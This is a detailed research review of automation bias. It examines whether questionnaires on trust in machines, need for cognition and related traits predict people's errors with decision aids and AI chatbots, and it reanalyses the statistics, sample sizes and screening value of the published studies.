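*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* used a task that would suit the missing test. Participants classified tissue samples, and half of the participants had help from an AI that was systematically wrong on one type of sample. On the ten samples of that type, the assisted group made 2.21 errors on average and the unassisted group made 0.69. Assisted participants who made more of these errors also rated the AI as more helpful, but they gave that rating after using it.

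This task is useful because people differed so much on it. If all 85 people in the assisted group had been equally likely to err, their error counts would have had a standard deviation of about 1.3 by chance. The actual standard deviation was 3.17, probably because most people made few errors and a minority made many. The reliability of these counts is about 0.92 by a standard formula for tests with right and wrong answers, assuming the ten samples were equally difficult. Most of the differences between people were therefore real, although some reflect skill at the task.

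With error scores that reliable, a study of the machine heuristic would not need a huge sample. If the true correlation between endorsement and errors is 0.20 and the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.90, the expected observed correlation is about 0.18. A sample of about 235 people, all receiving the AI's advice, would give an 80% chance of detecting it. Testing whether the belief matters only for machines would require adding a group that gets the same wrong advice under a human label. This raises the total to about 930 people if endorsement is unrelated to errors in that group. Participants should answer the seven items beforehand, with the original wording about machines in general.

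## Whether scores predict missed problems: monitoring and omission errors

A person who receives wrong advice can evaluate it. When an aid fails to give a warning, the person has to find the problem unprompted, by looking at the right gauge or image at the right time. Omission errors therefore depend heavily on attention, so a scale that predicted commission errors might not predict them.

*Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019) reports an experiment in which 96 people watched automated displays that were right 70%, 85% or 95% of the time. They overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, and detected fewer failures when their workload was high. Eye tracking showed that they divided their attention fairly equally among the displays, although one was much less reliable than another. If a display's actual reliability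 affects where people look so little, a general belief about machines may not affect it much either.

Researchers call it "complacency" when people monitor a system too little and so miss its failures. Merritt and colleagues point out that other work can draw people's attention away even from a system they don't trust much. But Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that people detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, so even someone with complete faith in a machine may watch it when they have nothing else to do.

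Workload may determine whether a belief can affect omission errors. For example, a sceptic and a believer whose warning system has failed to report a fault might both recognise it 90% of the time if they check the gauge, but their workload affects how often they check.

| Workload | Sceptic checks | Believer checks | Sceptic misses the fault | Believer misses the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 98% | 96% | 12% | 14% |
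| Moderate | 80% | 50% | 28% | 55% |
| Heavy | 20% | 10% | 82% | 91% |

The believer misses many more faults than the sceptic only when the workload is moderate. Both nearly always check when they have little to do, and neither checks often when overloaded. A researcher who tested a belief scale with a very easy or very demanding task could therefore find almost no relation between scores and omission errors, even though the belief mattered at a moderate workload.

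### The Complacency Potential Rating Scale

Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman published the Complacency Potential Rating Scale (CPRS) in 1993. They suggested that favourable attitudes to automation lead to "premature cognitive commitment", in which people settle on a view of something early and stop examining it. *Lessons Lost Nothing Can Go Wrong Automation Induced Complacency* (2021) reports that 139 undergraduates completed the original scale and that another 175 gave similar results. It lists the scale at 20 items, while Merritt and colleagues count 16, of which the original paper printed only 12.

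The CPRS is largely about whether machines are reliable and better than the alternative. One item is "I feel safer depositing my money at an ATM than with a human teller." Others compare computer-aided surgery with manual surgery, and computer searches with card catalogues. None of the 12 printed items is about how closely a person watches a machine. The CPRS therefore tests the hypothesis about machine superiority better than its name suggests, but measures monitoring less directly.

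The original analysis divided the items into four subscales with high alphas. Two later studies, one by Drzakowski and one by Merritt and colleagues, used the 12 printed items and found much lower alphas.

| Subscale | 1993 (139 students) | 2005 (253 students) | 2019 (475 online respondents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | .82 | .55 | .71 |
| Reliance | .85 | .29 | .39 |
| Trust | .89 | .30 | .38 |
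| Safety | .95 | .08 | .34 |

The missing items may explain part of the drop, since shorter scales have lower alphas. But the two remaining safety items had an alpha of .08, which means they were almost unrelated. Drzakowski notes that one item in the safety subscale is about programming a video recorder, while an item about cash machines protecting accounts from dishonest people is in the reliance subscale.

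The four-part structure also fitted poorly in the 2019 sample, with a CFI of .71 and an RMSEA of .12. Treating all the items as one scale fitted only slightly better (.76 and .11). Merritt and colleagues suggest that the original sample was too small to give a stable structure and that some of the technologies had gone out of use. Many researchers add up all the items anyway, and the full set had fairly good internal consistency in 2019, with an alpha of .74.

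Evidence that the CPRS predicts missed failures is older and harder to interpret. In *Individual-Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation*, 24 nonpilots did two flight tasks by hand while automation monitored the aircraft's systems. They also had to catch malfunctions that the automation missed. The researchers compared their performance with their CPRS scores and other traits. People caught fewer malfunctions when the automation's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. An experiment with 24 people can detect a large effect of reliability, but it has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation with a trait only if the correlation is about .54 or stronger.

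In *An Examination of Individual Differences in Monitoring for Automation Failures*, DeVries (2001) tested complacency potential together with proneness to boredom and everyday lapses of attention. DeVries concludes that personality affects who becomes complacent. But boredom or lapses of attention could make someone miss a failure whatever they think of machines. Merritt and colleagues write that many studies have found correlations between complacency potential and outcomes such as error detection, but that the correlations may be overestimates because many CPRS studies had small samples.

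### Attitudes to monitoring

Merritt and colleagues wrote ten new items about using and watching automation, most of which mention being busy or having other things to do. They did not name specific technologies, so that the items would not go out of date. After removing 25 people who answered carelessly or had very unusual answer patterns, they had a sample of 475 online workers with an average age of 35.

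The researchers explored the structure of the answers in half of the sample and checked it in the other half. The items formed two five-item scales. The fit was clearly better than that of the CPRS (CFI = .92, RMSEA = .08), although the CFI was still below the usual target.

- The alleviating-workload scale (alpha .84) measures willingness to hand work to automation. One item is "Automation should be used to ease people's workload."
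- The monitoring scale (alpha .77) measures attitudes to watching automation while it runs. One item is "Constantly monitoring an automated system's performance is a waste of time."

The two scales correlated at only .14, so people who liked handing over work were only slightly more likely to object to monitoring the machine. Propensity to trust machines correlated at .56 with the first scale and .16 with the second. Propensity scores therefore help predict whether people would switch an aid on, but are of little use in predicting whether they think they should monitor it.

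To see whether the scales predicted complacency, the researchers asked people to imagine being very busy and to say how often they would monitor automation in five situations, such as riding in a self-driving car or flying a full passenger jet on autopilot. Answers ranged from 1 (never) to 5 (constantly). The table gives each scale's correlation with these answers and a 95% interval calculated from the sample size.

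| Scale | Correlation with stated monitoring | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes against monitoring | −.38 | −.45 to −.30 |
| High expectations | −.25 | −.33 to −.16 |
| Propensity to trust machines | −.15 | −.24 to −.06 |
| All-or-none thinking | −.09 | −.18 to .00 |
| CPRS | −.08 | −.17 to .01 |
| Alleviating workload | −.07 | −.16 to .02 |
| Preference for multitasking | .00 | −.09 to .09 |

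The paper is inconsistent about what a high score on the monitoring scale means. It describes high scorers as less complacent in one passage and as less inclined to monitor in another. The items support the second description, because agreeing that monitoring is a waste of time raises the score, and the researchers reversed the scoring of the two items that favour monitoring. High scorers are therefore against monitoring, and the negative correlation means that they said they would monitor less.

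The abstract also gives the correlation as −.42, but the results section reports that number as a regression coefficient. The correlation table gives −.38. This agrees with the regression, in which adding the two new scales explained another 14% of the variation in stated monitoring, because a correlation of −.38 corresponds to 14% and one of −.42 would correspond to about 18%.

People with high expectations of automation said they would monitor it less, as the hypothesis predicts. When the researchers entered all the older scales together, high expectations was the only significant predictor. Each extra point on that scale was associated with 0.27 points less stated monitoring. The older scales jointly explained about 6% of the variation in stated monitoring, and adding the two new scales raised this to 16%.

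High expectations also seem to add some predictive power beyond attitudes about monitoring. The published correlations imply that attitudes against monitoring explain about 14% of the variation alone and about 17% when combined with high expectations. This small gain suggests that high expectations are partly distinct from the view that monitoring is pointless.

CPRS scores, by contrast, were almost unrelated to how much people said they would monitor, even though many of the scale's items are claims that machines are safer or more reliable than people or manual methods. Someone may reasonably think that an autopilot flies better than a human and still want to watch it on a plane full of passengers. People who expect a machine to be nearly perfect have less reason to watch it than people who only expect it to be better than a human.

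All these correlations concern what people said they would do, since nobody in the study monitored a system and no system failed. Merritt and colleagues acknowledge that people may monitor more when the danger is real. The strongest predictor also resembles the outcome. For one of its items, people rated whether they are likely to watch automation carefully for errors when they have a lot to do. For the outcome, they rated how often they would monitor it when very busy. A correlation of −.38 is rather modest for such similar questions.

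More frequent monitoring is not always better. If a fault takes ten minutes to become dangerous, checking every minute is enough, and checking every second leaves no time for anything else. Some researchers therefore define complacency as monitoring less often than the best rate for the task. The survey had no such standard, so a person who said they would monitor "sometimes" might have been complacent or sensible, depending on the system.

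### Tests that observed behaviour

The alleviating-workload and monitoring scales reflect two decisions an operator makes: whether to use an aid and whether to watch it. Drzakowski had already studied these decisions separately in the luggage-screening experiment. Students searched X-ray images for guns and knives, with help from a detector that labelled each bag safe or raised an alert. At first they could choose whether to use the detector, but they rarely used it and rarely disagreed with it, so there was little monitoring to study. For about half of the 253 students, the detector therefore ran on every bag.

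Monitoring was measured in those students (about 124) as the share of the detector's wrong verdicts that each student overruled. This share had a correlation of −.06 with CPRS scores (95% interval −.23 to .12). CPRS scores were also unrelated to how often students disagreed with the detector overall. They correlated with students' trust in the detector before the task (.23), but not after it.

This is one of the few direct comparisons of complacency scores with errors, but it is weak evidence against the scale. The 12 items had an alpha of only .60. If the monitoring scores had a reliability of .50, a true correlation of −.30 would appear as about −.16, which is well within the interval.

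The task also gave complacency little chance to appear. The detector took five seconds to scan a bag, which stayed on the screen during the scan. Students had no other task, a condition under which Parasuraman's group found very efficient detection. The thesis suggests that this may have hidden an effect.

The monitoring score also combined two kinds of mistake. Students could miss a gun by accepting a wrong "safe" verdict, or cause an unnecessary search by accepting a wrong alert. On easy images, they overruled wrong "safe" verdicts more often than wrong alerts, perhaps because they could see the weapon, but on harder images the difference disappeared. Drzakowski did not report how CPRS scores related to each kind of mistake, so the scores could have predicted missed weapons but not unnecessary searches. A wrong "safe" verdict also differs somewhat from an alarm that fails to sound, because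 the person receives it while already looking at the bag.

The timing of the trust ratings was a problem here, as in Hass's experiment. Students who trusted the detector more after the task had overruled fewer of its errors (standardised coefficient −.36), while trust before the task had a weaker relation that could have been chance (−.15, p = .11). The later ratings partly reflect which detector the students had, because some used one that was right 85% of the time and others used one that was right 65% of the time. The thesis's abstract describes the effect of trust on monitoring as positive, but in the results more trusting students disagreed with the detector less.

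Drzakowski's additional analysis by difficulty is more promising. Trust before the task was unrelated to how many of the detector's errors students caught on easy and medium images, but was significantly related to it on difficult ones. One explanation is that people who can see the answer themselves don't need to rely on their opinion of the machine. This was one of many analyses added after the main tests, so the result needs to be tested with new data. If it is replicated, attitudes should matter most for problems that are hard to see.

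Unlike the luggage screeners, who had no competing tasks, the US Army aviators handled four tasks at once. Their workload predicted whether they accepted an on-screen offer of automation, but their trust scores did not. Ranes and colleagues report an average workload rating of 20.8 when aviators accepted and 15.9 when they did not.

However, using the automation was not itself an error. The aviators' scores rose by about one point for every extra 10% of the time they left it on. Leaving it on did not make the work feel easier, and Ranes and colleagues suggest this was because the aviators kept monitoring it. The researchers recorded where the aviators looked but left those data out of the analysis, so the study does not show whether the more trusting aviators looked away sooner or missed more faults.

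Working operators may give more informative answers than students because they know the system. In *Understanding Is Key*, a field study of rail signallers, those who had more faith in their automation and understood it better seemed more content to leave it unmonitored, and they intervened less often. Understanding distinguished the signallers better than their views of the system's reliability or competence did. This is some evidence against belief in machine superiority being the main influence, since a signaller can understand a system well without thinking it better than a colleague. The study also leaves open whether watching less was a mistake, because someone who knows when a system is likely to go wrong can safely ignore it the rest of the time.

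### Measuring omission errors directly

Merritt and colleagues recommend testing the monitoring scale with eye tracking, or by measuring how long people take to notice that an aid has failed. Eye tracking is especially useful with reliable aids because it records how often a person checks a gauge throughout the session, including when the aid is working. Error counts are very noisy when the aid misses only a few problems, and an aid that catches 95% of problems needs 400 of them to produce 20 misses.

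People can look at a display and still miss what it shows. In earlier research reviewed by Merritt and colleagues, operators who missed automation failures had looked less at the automated part of the screen. Yet when other researchers moved the automated task to the centre of the screen, people still missed failures. A study should therefore record both where people look and whether they report the fault. If strong believers look less often, their belief may affect attention. If they look just as often but still miss more faults, they may be looking without expecting to find anything wrong.

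Studies also need a comparison group without the aid, like the one in Skitka's experiment. Otherwise, a scale that only predicts who is bad at the task could seem to predict omission errors.

Researchers should also plan for smaller correlations than those in the online survey. Suppose that what people say about monitoring correlates at .40 with how often they look, and that the scales are related to looking only through what people say. Attitudes against monitoring would then correlate at about −.15 with looking, and high expectations at −.10. A study would need about 350 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the first correlation, and well over 700 for the second. Detecting a correlation with missed faults would require still more people, since missing a fault also depends on whether a person recognises it when they look.

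## Belief scores compared with need for cognition

Need for cognition (NFC) is the main alternative to belief as a predictor of automation-bias errors, because people may fail to check an aid just to save effort (the cognitive-miser explanation). A belief scale is more useful if it predicts errors better than NFC does, or predicts errors that NFC does not. Three experiments published in 2026 give the most direct comparison, but they measured trust in AI and used none of the belief scales.

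John Cacioppo and Richard Petty introduced the NFC scale in 1982. People rate how well statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems" describe them, and none of the statements mentions machines. The most common version has 18 items, but researchers who study decision aids usually use only four to six. If the items correlate at .35 on average, alpha is .91 for 18 items and .68 for four. A true correlation of −.30 with errors would appear as about −.29 with the 18-item version and −.25 with the four-item version. Any noise in the error scores would weaken both correlations further.

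### Willingness to check and the payoff of checking

In Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, the researchers treat the acceptance of wrong advice as a choice, which people may make without much awareness. People accept a suggestion when checking it looks like more trouble than it is worth. In its simplest form, a person checks when

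$$p \times V > C$$

where *p* is how likely they think the aid is to be wrong, *V* is what they would gain by catching a mistake, and *C* is the effort of checking. Belief in machine superiority should lower *p*, so checking seems to have a smaller payoff. High NFC should lower *C*, because effortful thinking is less unpleasant for people who enjoy it.

Suppose catching a mistake is worth 10 points. Checking is then worth 3 points to a sceptic who thinks the aid is wrong 30% of the time, and 0.5 points to a believer who thinks it is wrong 5% of the time.

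| Task | NFC | Cost of checking | Sceptic | Believer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | High | 0.4 | Checks | Checks |
| Easy to check | Low | 2 | Checks | Does not check |
| Hard to check | High | 2 | Checks | Does not check |
| Hard to check | Low | 5 | Does not check | Does not check |

In this example, belief matters only for people with low need for cognition when checking is easy, and only for people with high need for cognition when checking is hard. Researchers who measure both traits should therefore test their interaction, without assuming it has the same direction in every task.

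Vasconcelos and colleagues found some support for the general account in experiments where people used an AI's help to find the exit of a maze. People followed fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In another condition, the display showed the AI's path and turned it blue from the point where it illegally crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this display followed a wrong suggestion. When checking takes almost no effort, few people make errors, so neither trait can predict much about who makes them.

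NFC could also correlate with fewer errors for reasons other than checking. People who enjoy thinking may ask the aid for help less often, or they may be better at the task. An experiment has to separate these explanations from checking before it can show that willingness to check reduces errors.

### Meals, mazes and imaginary patients

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to pick out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement. A simulated AI suggested an answer and explained it, but it was wrong on a quarter of the questions. Some displays showed the suggestion at once, while "cognitive forcing" designs made people answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw it.

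With the forcing designs, the rate at which people followed a wrong suggestion about the ingredient fell from 64% to 48%. The workers also answered four need for cognition (NFC) questions partway through, and the researchers split the workers in half by score. The table covers only the questions where the AI was wrong.

| | High NFC | Low NFC |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the suggestion, shown at once | 77% | 50% |
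| Followed the suggestion, forcing design | 57% | 37% |
| Found the right ingredient, shown at once | 8% | 9% |
| Found the right ingredient, forcing design | 29% | 26% |

People high in need for cognition followed wrong suggestions more often than people low in it, the opposite of what the cognitive-miser explanation predicts. When the suggestion was shown immediately, the gap was 27 percentage points. Buçinca and colleagues reported no test of this gap, but the published standard errors give a 95% interval of roughly 12 to 42 points.

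High-NFC people were nevertheless much better at the task overall. The published averages imply that, when the suggestion was right and on screen from the start, they found the right ingredient about 85% of the time, compared with 57% for the low-NFC half. If we count those answers as following right advice, *d′* is 0.31 for the high-NFC half and 0.18 for the low-NFC half, with criteria of −0.89 and −0.09 respectively. The two halves differed little in telling good suggestions from bad, but high-NFC people were much more inclined to follow the AI.

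Carelessness could also explain the gap. When the AI was wrong and its suggestion appeared at once, low-NFC people chose an ingredient that was neither right nor the AI's 38% of the time, compared with 16% for high-NFC people. Someone who clicks through a list of ten options without much thought will agree with the AI less often, whether it is right or wrong. If the score is based only on questions where the AI was wrong, this would look like resistance to bad advice.

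Buçinca and colleagues concluded that forcing designs helped high-NFC people more than low-NFC people. With those designs, the rate at which participants followed wrong suggestions fell by 20 points in the high-NFC half, which was statistically significant, and by 13 points in the low-NFC half, which was not. But the difference between the two reductions is 7 points, with a standard error of about 11, so the experiment gives weak evidence that the benefit depends on NFC.

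In the maze experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues expected an explanation (the AI's path drawn on the maze) to make less difference to high-NFC people, who would check the suggestion anyway. They did not find this pattern in the hardest mazes, where 170 people each saw three wrong suggestions. The estimated interaction was 0.35 (95% interval −0.76 to 1.49), so the experiment could not rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. An additional analysis of medium-sized mazes did show the expected pattern. The researchers suggest that the hardest mazes led nearly everyone to rely on the AI. Neither analysis shows whether high-NFC people made fewer commission errors, because both concern who benefits from an explanation.

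*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) tested that more directly, and measured NFC before the task. In the larger experiment, 316 people spent 20 minutes prescribing medicines to imaginary aliens by working through logical rules, some with a countdown on screen. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. The researchers scored how often people gave the AI's answer when it was not the best.

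People who followed more of the poor recommendations in the first ten minutes also tended to follow more in the last ten. If people's underlying rates are roughly normally distributed, the published statistics imply a reliability of about .7 for the whole-session score. Some of this consistency reflects the design, because some people saw the recommendation straight away and others only after answering.

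Yet NFC did not significantly predict who followed the poor recommendations. The result closest to significance was in the group without a countdown, where high-NFC people followed somewhat fewer of them (p = .10). The paper prints this correlation as −.31, but with 138 people a correlation that large would have a p-value below .001. A p-value of .10 fits a correlation of about −.14, with a 95% interval from −.30 to .03. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that the game-like puzzles may have motivated everyone to think, and that their four-item NFC measure was noisy.

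### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured the same people's trust in AI, need for cognition and fluid intelligence, which is the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems. Their three experiments and a small extra sample included 1,372 people, who gave 9,593 answers.

Everyone solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people answer 10. Most participants could ask a chatbot for help. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

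Study 1 tested 359 people in a laboratory, 121 of them without a chatbot. The others consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. After consulting it, they gave its answer 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. People solved 45.8% of the puzzles correctly without a chatbot, 71.0% when one was available and right, and 31.5% when one was available and wrong.

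In Study 2, some of the 485 participants had a 30-second limit for each puzzle. In Study 3, about half of the 450 participants earned money for right answers and learned immediately whether each answer was correct. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers the chatbot gave them, compared with 20.0% for the other half.

Shaw and Nave then pooled the data to examine individual differences in two ways. First, they looked at puzzles where people had consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. People gave its wrong answer 73.2% of the time, rejected it and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still answered wrongly 7.1% of the time. Shaw and Nave compared the cases where people followed the wrong answer with those where they rejected it and answered correctly. Second, they examined the accuracy gap, or how much more often people answered correctly when the chatbot was right than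 when it was wrong.

The table gives the odds ratio for a score one standard deviation higher on each measure, along with its natural logarithm. The logarithms let readers compare the strength of predictors that point in opposite directions. For example, odds ratios of 4 and 0.25 are equally strong, and their logarithms are +1.39 and −1.39.

| Measure | Following a wrong answer: odds ratio (95% interval) | Logarithm | Accuracy gap: odds ratio (95% interval) | Logarithm |
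|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | 4.36 (2.95 to 6.46) | +1.47 | 2.81 (2.36 to 3.34) | +1.03 |
| NFC | 0.46 (0.33 to 0.64) | −0.78 | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | −0.19 |
| Fluid intelligence | 0.37 (0.26 to 0.51) | −0.99 | 0.69 (0.57 to 0.83) | −0.37 |

Trust was about 1.9 times as strong a predictor as need for cognition for following wrong answers, and about 5.5 times as strong for the accuracy gap. Trust's advantage over fluid intelligence was smaller. For following wrong answers, the intervals for trust and fluid intelligence (ignoring the sign) overlap too much to tell clearly which predicts better.

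These are large effects for questionnaires. If we leave out cases where people rejected the chatbot's answer but were still wrong, people followed wrong answers about 79% of the time. Starting from that figure, the odds ratios imply that being one standard deviation above average corresponds to a rate of about 94% for trust, 63% for NFC and 58% for fluid intelligence. Payment and immediate feedback together had an odds ratio of 0.38 for following wrong answers, about the same as one standard deviation of fluid intelligence.

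The accuracy gap partly measures general reliance on the chatbot. Someone who never consults it has no gap, however poor they are at spotting its mistakes, while someone who consults it on every puzzle and always accepts its answer has the largest possible gap, half of which may come from accepting right answers. The figure of 2.81 therefore shows that trusting people's results depended more on the chatbot, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

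#### Consulting the chatbot and following it

Study 1 helps to separate these steps. The table gives the odds ratio per standard deviation for each one.

| Measure | Consulting the chatbot | Following a wrong answer after consulting it | Answering correctly when the chatbot was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | 1.64 | 3.47 | 0.36 |
| NFC | 0.65 | 0.74 (p = .41) | 1.86 |
| Fluid intelligence | 0.70 (p = .06) | 0.23 | 1.96 |

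People with a higher need for cognition consulted the chatbot less and did better on puzzles where it was wrong. But once they had consulted it, they were not reliably better at rejecting a wrong answer. That estimate is imprecise (95% interval 0.36 to 1.51), so need for cognition could have protected people a good deal or not at all.

Selection may also have hidden some protective effect of NFC. Suppose that a high-NFC person solves five of the seven puzzles alone and asks the chatbot about the other two. They will rarely notice a mistake on those two, because they have no good answer of their own to compare with the chatbot's. A low-NFC person who asks about all seven will get help on some easy puzzles, where wrong answers are easier to spot. The high-NFC person could then follow a larger share of the wrong answers they see, even while making fewer errors overall.

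In Study 2, need for cognition again did not reliably predict whether people followed the chatbot after consulting it (odds ratio 0.84, p = .16). This analysis combined the chatbot's right and wrong answers, so it measured general reliance rather than commission errors. Fluid intelligence did not reliably predict following either (odds ratio 1.09, p = .48), although it had strongly predicted the rejection of wrong answers in Study 1. This would be expected if more intelligent people accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones. Trust still predicted following (odds ratio about 2.5).

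Study 2 also compared people who consulted the chatbot at least twice with those who used it once or never. The frequent users trusted AI more and had slightly lower NFC (3.36 against 3.57). But the published p-value for the NFC difference is far too small. The test had about 2,400 degrees of freedom in a sample of 485 people, so the data seem to have included each person several times. If they included everyone six times, the test statistic should be about 2.5 instead of 6.2, which would still be evidence of a difference, but much weaker.

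### Whether trust really predicts better

People rated their trust in AI after the puzzles, so those who had noticed the chatbot's mistakes may have reported less trust. This is especially likely in Study 3, where about half of the participants learned which of their answers were wrong.

That could change the ranking. If slightly under half of trust's apparent effect on following wrong answers came from the session itself, trust would be no stronger than NFC. In Hass's experiment, the correlation between trust and use of the aid was more than three quarters smaller when students rated their trust before the main task instead of after it. The same proportional drop in trust's effect on following wrong answers would leave trust well behind both NFC and fluid intelligence. For the accuracy gap, trust could lose about four fifths of its effect and still match NFC.

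People also answered the NFC questions after the puzzles. Struggling with seven puzzles might make someone less likely to say they enjoy thinking. But the NFC questions are about thinking in general, so a few wrong answers from a chatbot should affect NFC scores less than belief scores.

The trust scale had only three items, all about trust in AI, so it would not have measured belief in machine superiority even if it had been given beforehand. The results therefore do not show that the perfect automation schema, propensity to trust machines or the machine heuristic would have predicted the same errors.

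Other features of the experiments favoured NFC and fluid intelligence. People who distrust their first thought and work through the problem do better on the puzzles, and the two measures largely identify these people. The chatbot's wrong answer was also always the tempting one, so many people would have given it without any help. In Study 1, people without a chatbot got 54.2% of the puzzles wrong, compared with 68.5% for people with access to a wrong chatbot. The chatbot accounted for about 14 of those 68.5 percentage points, or roughly a fifth of that group's errors. Participants did not record an answer before consulting it, so the experiments cannot show which errors it caused.

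Counting only correct answers as successful rejections gives another advantage to people who are good at puzzles. Two people might each receive ten wrong answers from the chatbot and reject four of them. If the better puzzle solver then gets all four right and the other gets two right, their odds of following the chatbot rather than correctly rejecting it are 6 to 4 and 6 to 2. That is an odds ratio of 2, even though they rejected its answers equally often. This may partly explain why NFC looks protective in the pooled data but did not reliably predict following in Study 1.

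So the timing of the questionnaires probably exaggerated the role of trust, and the choice of puzzles and the scoring probably exaggerated the roles of NFC and fluid intelligence. It is much less certain how the three predictors rank in strength than that trust had a role of its own. Trust is unlikely to have merely reflected low NFC or low intelligence, because the correlations between the individual measures in Study 1 were no stronger than .19 in either direction.

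A fairer comparison would have people complete a belief scale, the 18-item NFC scale and a test of fluid intelligence some days before the task. They would then answer each question alone, see the advice and answer again. The aid's mistakes should differ from the ones people tend to make on their own. If belief correlates at .20 with commission errors and NFC at −.10, and the two scales are only weakly related, about 200 people would be enough to detect the correlation with belief, before allowing for noise. Showing that it is stronger than the correlation with NFC would take about 1,360.

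### Resisting a chatbot that argues back

A chatbot can also defend a wrong answer when someone questions it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, logic, probability and general facts. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each and answered again. In most conversations, the adviser was a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was true.

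After the first three experiments, which used students at one American university, participants completed a questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion. Of its ten subscales, need for cognition was the most clearly related to the results. When participants scored one standard deviation higher on it, the adviser's success rate in changing their answers was 3.9 percentage points lower (p = .005), and their confidence moved 3.6 points less towards its answer (p < .001). After correction for testing ten subscales, the result for confidence remained significant (p = .009), but the result for changed answers narrowly did not (p = .054).

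The effect is modest. If an adviser normally persuaded 60% of people, a drop of 3.9 points would correspond to an odds ratio of about 0.85, much closer to 1 than the 0.46 in Shaw and Nave's pooled data. The outcome also differs, because Jones and colleagues accounted for whether the adviser's answer was true but averaged their estimate over true and false answers. The estimate shows that high-NFC people were harder to persuade in general, but not that they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

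Participants did not complete a belief scale, so the experiments cannot show whether NFC matters more or less than a belief about machines. They also do not show whether NFC protects people equally against human advisers, as the cognitive-miser explanation implies. The fourth experiment included human advisers, but the researchers had dropped the persuasion questionnaire by then.

They did ask people to rate the assistant afterwards, and the ratings show that people can have a low opinion of an assistant and still follow its advice. In the first experiment, some participants had an assistant that argued for the wrong answer four times in a row, and they learned the correct answer each time. They later rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7. Yet 61% of them adopted its answer on the fifth question, which they had felt unsure about. That answer was right for about half of the participants, so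 following it was not always an error.

Students who rated their own subject expertise higher were more confident and more often right on the initial questions, but they were no harder to persuade (p = .40). How sure people were about the particular question mattered more. Across the four experiments, the researchers' model predicts that a language model arguing for a wrong answer would win over 82% of people who had the right answer and were 50% confident in it, and 60% of those who were 90% confident. That 22-point difference is more than five times the difference associated with one standard deviation of NFC. Confidence can also vary from question to question within the same person, which a questionnaire about general traits cannot measure.

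## What a score can be used for: selecting, training and warning users

No published test appears to show that a belief scale predicts commission errors, but an employer can estimate how useful such a scale would be if it did. Suppose its scores correlate at 0.20 with errors, both are normally distributed, and the employer flags the 20% of people with the highest scores. About 28% of those flagged would be among the 20% of people who make the most errors, compared with 20% if the employer flagged people at random.

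### Screening with a weak predictor

The method comes from Taylor and Russell, who asked in 1939 what proportion of the applicants selected by a test would succeed. Adapted to errors, the formula in *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension* becomes

$$P(\text{worst fifth} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{P(X \ge 0.84,\; Y \ge 0.84)}{P(X \ge 0.84)}$$

Here *X* is the belief score and *Y* is the error score, both measured in standard deviations from the average. A fifth of people score above 0.84 on each. If the correlation between the two scores is 0.20, 5.68% of people score above 0.84 on both. So about 28% of the people in the top fifth for belief (5.68 divided by 20) are also in the top fifth for errors.

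| Correlation with errors | Share of flagged people in the worst fifth | Number out of 200 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 40 |
| 0.10 | 24% | 48 |
| 0.20 | 28% | 57 |
| 0.40 | 38% | 76 |
| 0.60 | 50% | 99 |

With a correlation of 0.20, an employer that flags 200 of its 1,000 workers flags 143 who are not among the worst fifth and misses 143 who are.

A belief score is therefore a poor reason to exclude anyone from a job. If the replacements come from the people with lower scores, about 18% of them will be error-prone too. Rejecting 200 people would then leave the employer with about 21 fewer error-prone workers, or one fewer for every nine or ten rejections. At a correlation of 0.10, each reduction of one takes about 20 rejections. If people accept wrong advice 60% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, excluding the fifth with the highest scores lowers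 the rate only to about 59%. The forcing designs in the meal experiment lowered it by 16 points without excluding anyone.

A mistake does much less harm in assigning extra training than in selecting users, so a weak score is easier to justify for training. But the score affects who should be trained only within a narrow range. Suppose training helps only people in the worst fifth. The employer should then train only flagged people if the benefit to each person helped is between 3.5 and 5.6 times the cost of training one person. Above that range it should train everyone, and below it no one. A short course on an aid's known weaknesses is probably worth giving to everyone.

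An employer who already has a test of skill gains even less from the belief score. In the earlier example, where skill correlated −0.40 with errors and belief 0.20, 38.1% of the people flagged by skill alone would be in the worst fifth. Adding the belief score would raise that to about 38.6%, or one more person in every 200 flagged.

These figures depend on the normal distribution. Allred, in *Alternatives to the Validity Coefficient for Reporting the Test-Criterion Relationship*, shows two invented sets of test results with the same correlation of .65. In one, everybody with a high test score does well in the job, while people with low scores range from very bad to very good. In the other, job performance is more predictable for the low scorers. Belief scores could be similarly lopsided. Committed sceptics might rarely accept wrong advice, while believers might include both careful and careless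 people. Only a low score would then help predict errors. An employer with real data should plot the error rate at each level of the score before choosing a cut-off.

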